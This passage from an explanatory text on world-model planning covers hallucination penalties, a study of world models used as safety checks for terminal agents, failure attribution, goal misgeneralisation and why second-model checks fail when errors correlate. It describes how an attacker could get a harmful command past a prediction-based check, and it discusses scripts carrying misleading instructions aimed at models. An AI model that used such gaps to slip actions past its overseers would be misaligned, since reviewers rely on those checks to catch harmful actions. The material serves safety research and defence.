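The five models form an ensemble, meaning they were trained separately for the same job. The planner adds a penalty where their predictions differ, on the theory that the predictions match only where the models have learned something true. The penalty helped on Wall, but less than the round-trip check. The other four models probably learned from the same faulty positions, and if so, they would have made the same mistake and their predictions would have matched.

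Researchers who train policies inside a world model use similar penalties on the reward. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to estimate how far a predicted sequence is hallucinated, on a score H, and reduces the reward R accordingly:

R̂ = (1 − αH) · R

With α = 0.5 and H = 0.8, a predicted success would earn 60% of its normal reward. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) instead asks an AI judge more than once whether a predicted attempt succeeded and lowers the reward if the answers differ. The researchers consider this more useful than comparing the videos, because low-level differences between them often have nothing to do with the task.

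*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses warning signals from the world model itself to decide which data to collect. Separate signals cover the encoder, the prediction step and the decoder. By collecting more data where the signals were high, the researchers adapted a 350-million-weight model to a new environment with as few as 50 recorded trajectories.

All these penalties depend on the model, or its judge, being uncertain in the cases where the model is wrong. The corridor example would avoid them if the model were confident in its figure of 0.005.

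### Predicting what a script will do

In the cases so far, the planner found the model's mistakes by accident, but an attacker could look for them on purpose. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studies this danger for software agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Some developers propose having a world model predict a command's result as text, so that the agent can check the result before running the command. An attacker who got the model to predict a harmless result could then get a harmful command past this safety check.

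The researchers wrote a benchmark of 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven kinds of difficulty, including heavy computation, randomness, recent software changes and dependence on the computer's surroundings. They asked two models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, to predict each script's exact output and its exit code, a number that shows whether the script finished without an error. They also ran every script in an isolated environment to get the actual results.

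The two models predicted the exit code correctly for 91% and 77% of the scripts, and the exact output for 48% and 23%. The 95% failure rate in the paper's abstract matches the worst single result, Qwen-AgentWorld's output predictions for scripts that depend on their surroundings. The model lacked facts it needed for those scripts, such as the state of the network, so no predictor could have done much better than guessing. A wrong output is also often harmless, since a single wrong character counts as a failure.

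How the scripts ended says more about the models as safety checks.

| What the script really did | Number of scripts | Correct exit code, Qwen-AgentWorld | Correct exit code, Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished normally | 612 | 97% | 88% |
| Ended in an error | 13 | 31% | 8% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 75 | 49% | 1% |

Both models tended to predict that a script would work. In a further test, they underestimated running times in 95% of cases, sometimes predicting under a second for scripts that took tens of minutes. A reviewer who relied on these predictions would get good ones when scripts ran normally, but false reassurance in the rare cases the check was meant to catch. Only 13 scripts ended in an error, so those percentages are rough.

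The models did better on scripts that contained misleading instructions aimed at them, which language models often handle badly. Qwen-AgentWorld gave the right output for 96% of these scripts, and Code World Model for 55%. Imgrund and colleagues tested predictions, not complete attacks, and they knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a model. They recommend giving the model more facts about the computer, asking it for several predictions and comparing them, limiting the resources a script can use, and treating both the agent and the world model as untrusted. A world model also adds a risk because it keeps a record of everything the agent has done. A password that the agent deleted from the computer may still be in the model's input.

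### Finding out which part failed

An engineer investigating a bad plan will want to know which part of the system caused it. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from data to behavior into six stages: observations, the agent's estimate of its current state, prediction, evaluation and planning, action, and learning from feedback. It uses these stages to show where the research supports safety claims and where nobody has yet worked out which stage is responsible for a failure.

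Their example is a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The state estimate loses track of the obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in the controls leaves too little time to stop. Each stage contributed, and the collision alone doesn't show which one to repair. Someone who looked at the prediction might blame the prediction step, though it predicted correctly from a wrong state estimate.

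The Wall experiments show that where a failure appears can be misleading about its cause. The plans got worse during the search, and limiting the search improved them, so an engineer could reasonably have blamed the planner. But the mistake was in the stored positions, and Tian and colleagues found it only by comparing those positions with the images.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish knowing enough to do a task from knowing enough to do it safely. Two situations can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in which action is safe, and training a model to predict reward doesn't teach it to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues add that accidental errors and deliberate attacks need separate investigation even if the resulting plans look the same, and that the growing capability of world models over time does not in itself show that they have become safer.

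### What agents without a model get wrong

Model-free agents don't make multi-step predictions, so they can't exploit errors in them. An agent that learns by acting in the real environment also corrects its mistakes as it goes. If it overestimates the value of driving down a corridor, it will drive down it, collide with someone and lower its estimate. A planner whose model learned from old recordings gets no such correction until someone updates the model.

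Model-free agents can suffer from the optimizer's curse too. Agents that learn a value for each action, such as those Yau and colleagues studied, update each value from the highest value at the next step, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is too high on average. The reward can also be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds on an earlier theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues, which shows that on large sets of policies almost any imperfect reward can rank policies in the wrong order. Whenever a faulty model ranks two policies in the wrong order, some faulty reward would do the same in the real world. The reverse is not always true, so a wrong reward can cause failures that no wrong model could. On a small set of policies, however, some imperfect reward is always safe, while there may be no safe imperfect model.

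A model-free agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the post room was beside a green door in every training run. The policy might learn to go to the post room or to go to green doors, and both earn the same reward in training. If the post room then moves to another floor, a robot that learned to go to green doors will drive skilfully to the green door and stop there. Its output, "left, 0.95", looks the same as it did when the robot was right.

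The same mistake might be visible in a planner. Its model could predict that the robot will be at the green door with the parcel still on board, and a reviewer could notice that the plan doesn't deliver the parcel. But a planner can also have the wrong goal, if its objective is a learned score or a picture of a green door. The prediction would then be correct and the score high, and the reviewer would have to work out that the objective rewarded the wrong thing.

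A model-free policy gives reviewers no predictions to check, so they can't be misled by a false one. Whether that is an advantage depends on how reviewers use predictions, since a convincing display can make people trust a plan too much. Nobody appears to have counted both kinds of failure on the same tasks, so there are no measurements of which design fails more often or which failures people catch.

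The policy of an agent such as DreamerV3 may pick up the world model's mistakes during training, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did, and it then acts without a prediction to check.

### When a second model can catch the error

A reviewer could use a second model to score the chosen plan. Selection favours plans that the first model overrates, but it doesn't inflate the second model's score if the two models' errors are independent.

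The example of 1,000 equally good plans shows how much that condition matters. The planner's model underestimates the winning plan's cost by 3.2 standard deviations. If the two models' errors have correlation ρ, the second model will underestimate it by about ρ × 3.2 standard deviations.

| Correlation between the errors | Error in the planner's model | Error in the second model | Gap between them |
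|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

In the first row, the disagreement is large enough to notice despite the second model's random errors. In the last row, those errors would hide the disagreement, and the reviewer would see two models in near-perfect agreement about a plan that both overrate.

A second network trained on different examples from the same source may not be independent enough of the first. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the chosen treatment's predicted benefit is false, even though the model is accurate on average and well calibrated, the data come from a randomised experiment, and the analysts keep separate data for checking. The model is a straight line that predicts the strongest treatment works best, but there are few data at that end and the real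 benefit there is zero. A second straight line fitted to other data from the same experiment would probably make the same mistake.

Suppose the delivery robot's model learned from recordings made during lessons, when the corridor is empty. Five networks trained on those recordings might all put the risk near 0.005. A check that uses the school timetable would contradict them, even if it were a single crude rule, because it has information the recordings lack. The same goes for a simulator built from physical equations, which makes mistakes but not ones learned from the robot's data. Wang and colleagues warn that when a predictor and an evaluator share data or internal representations, one fault can affect both.

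The second model must also not be used in the search. If the planner minimises the average of two independent models' scores, the chosen plan's error falls from 3.2 to about 2.3, so the plans improve. But both models now score it about 2.3 too low on average, so comparing them no longer reveals the error. Using the second model to veto plans has the same weakness if the planner can keep proposing plans until one is accepted, because it is then searching for plans on which both models are wrong.

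The person reviewing the plan also relies on a model of the corridor. She can catch the error in the 0.005 figure if she knows when lessons end. If everything she knows about the corridor comes from the robot's display, her approval adds no information beyond the planner's score.
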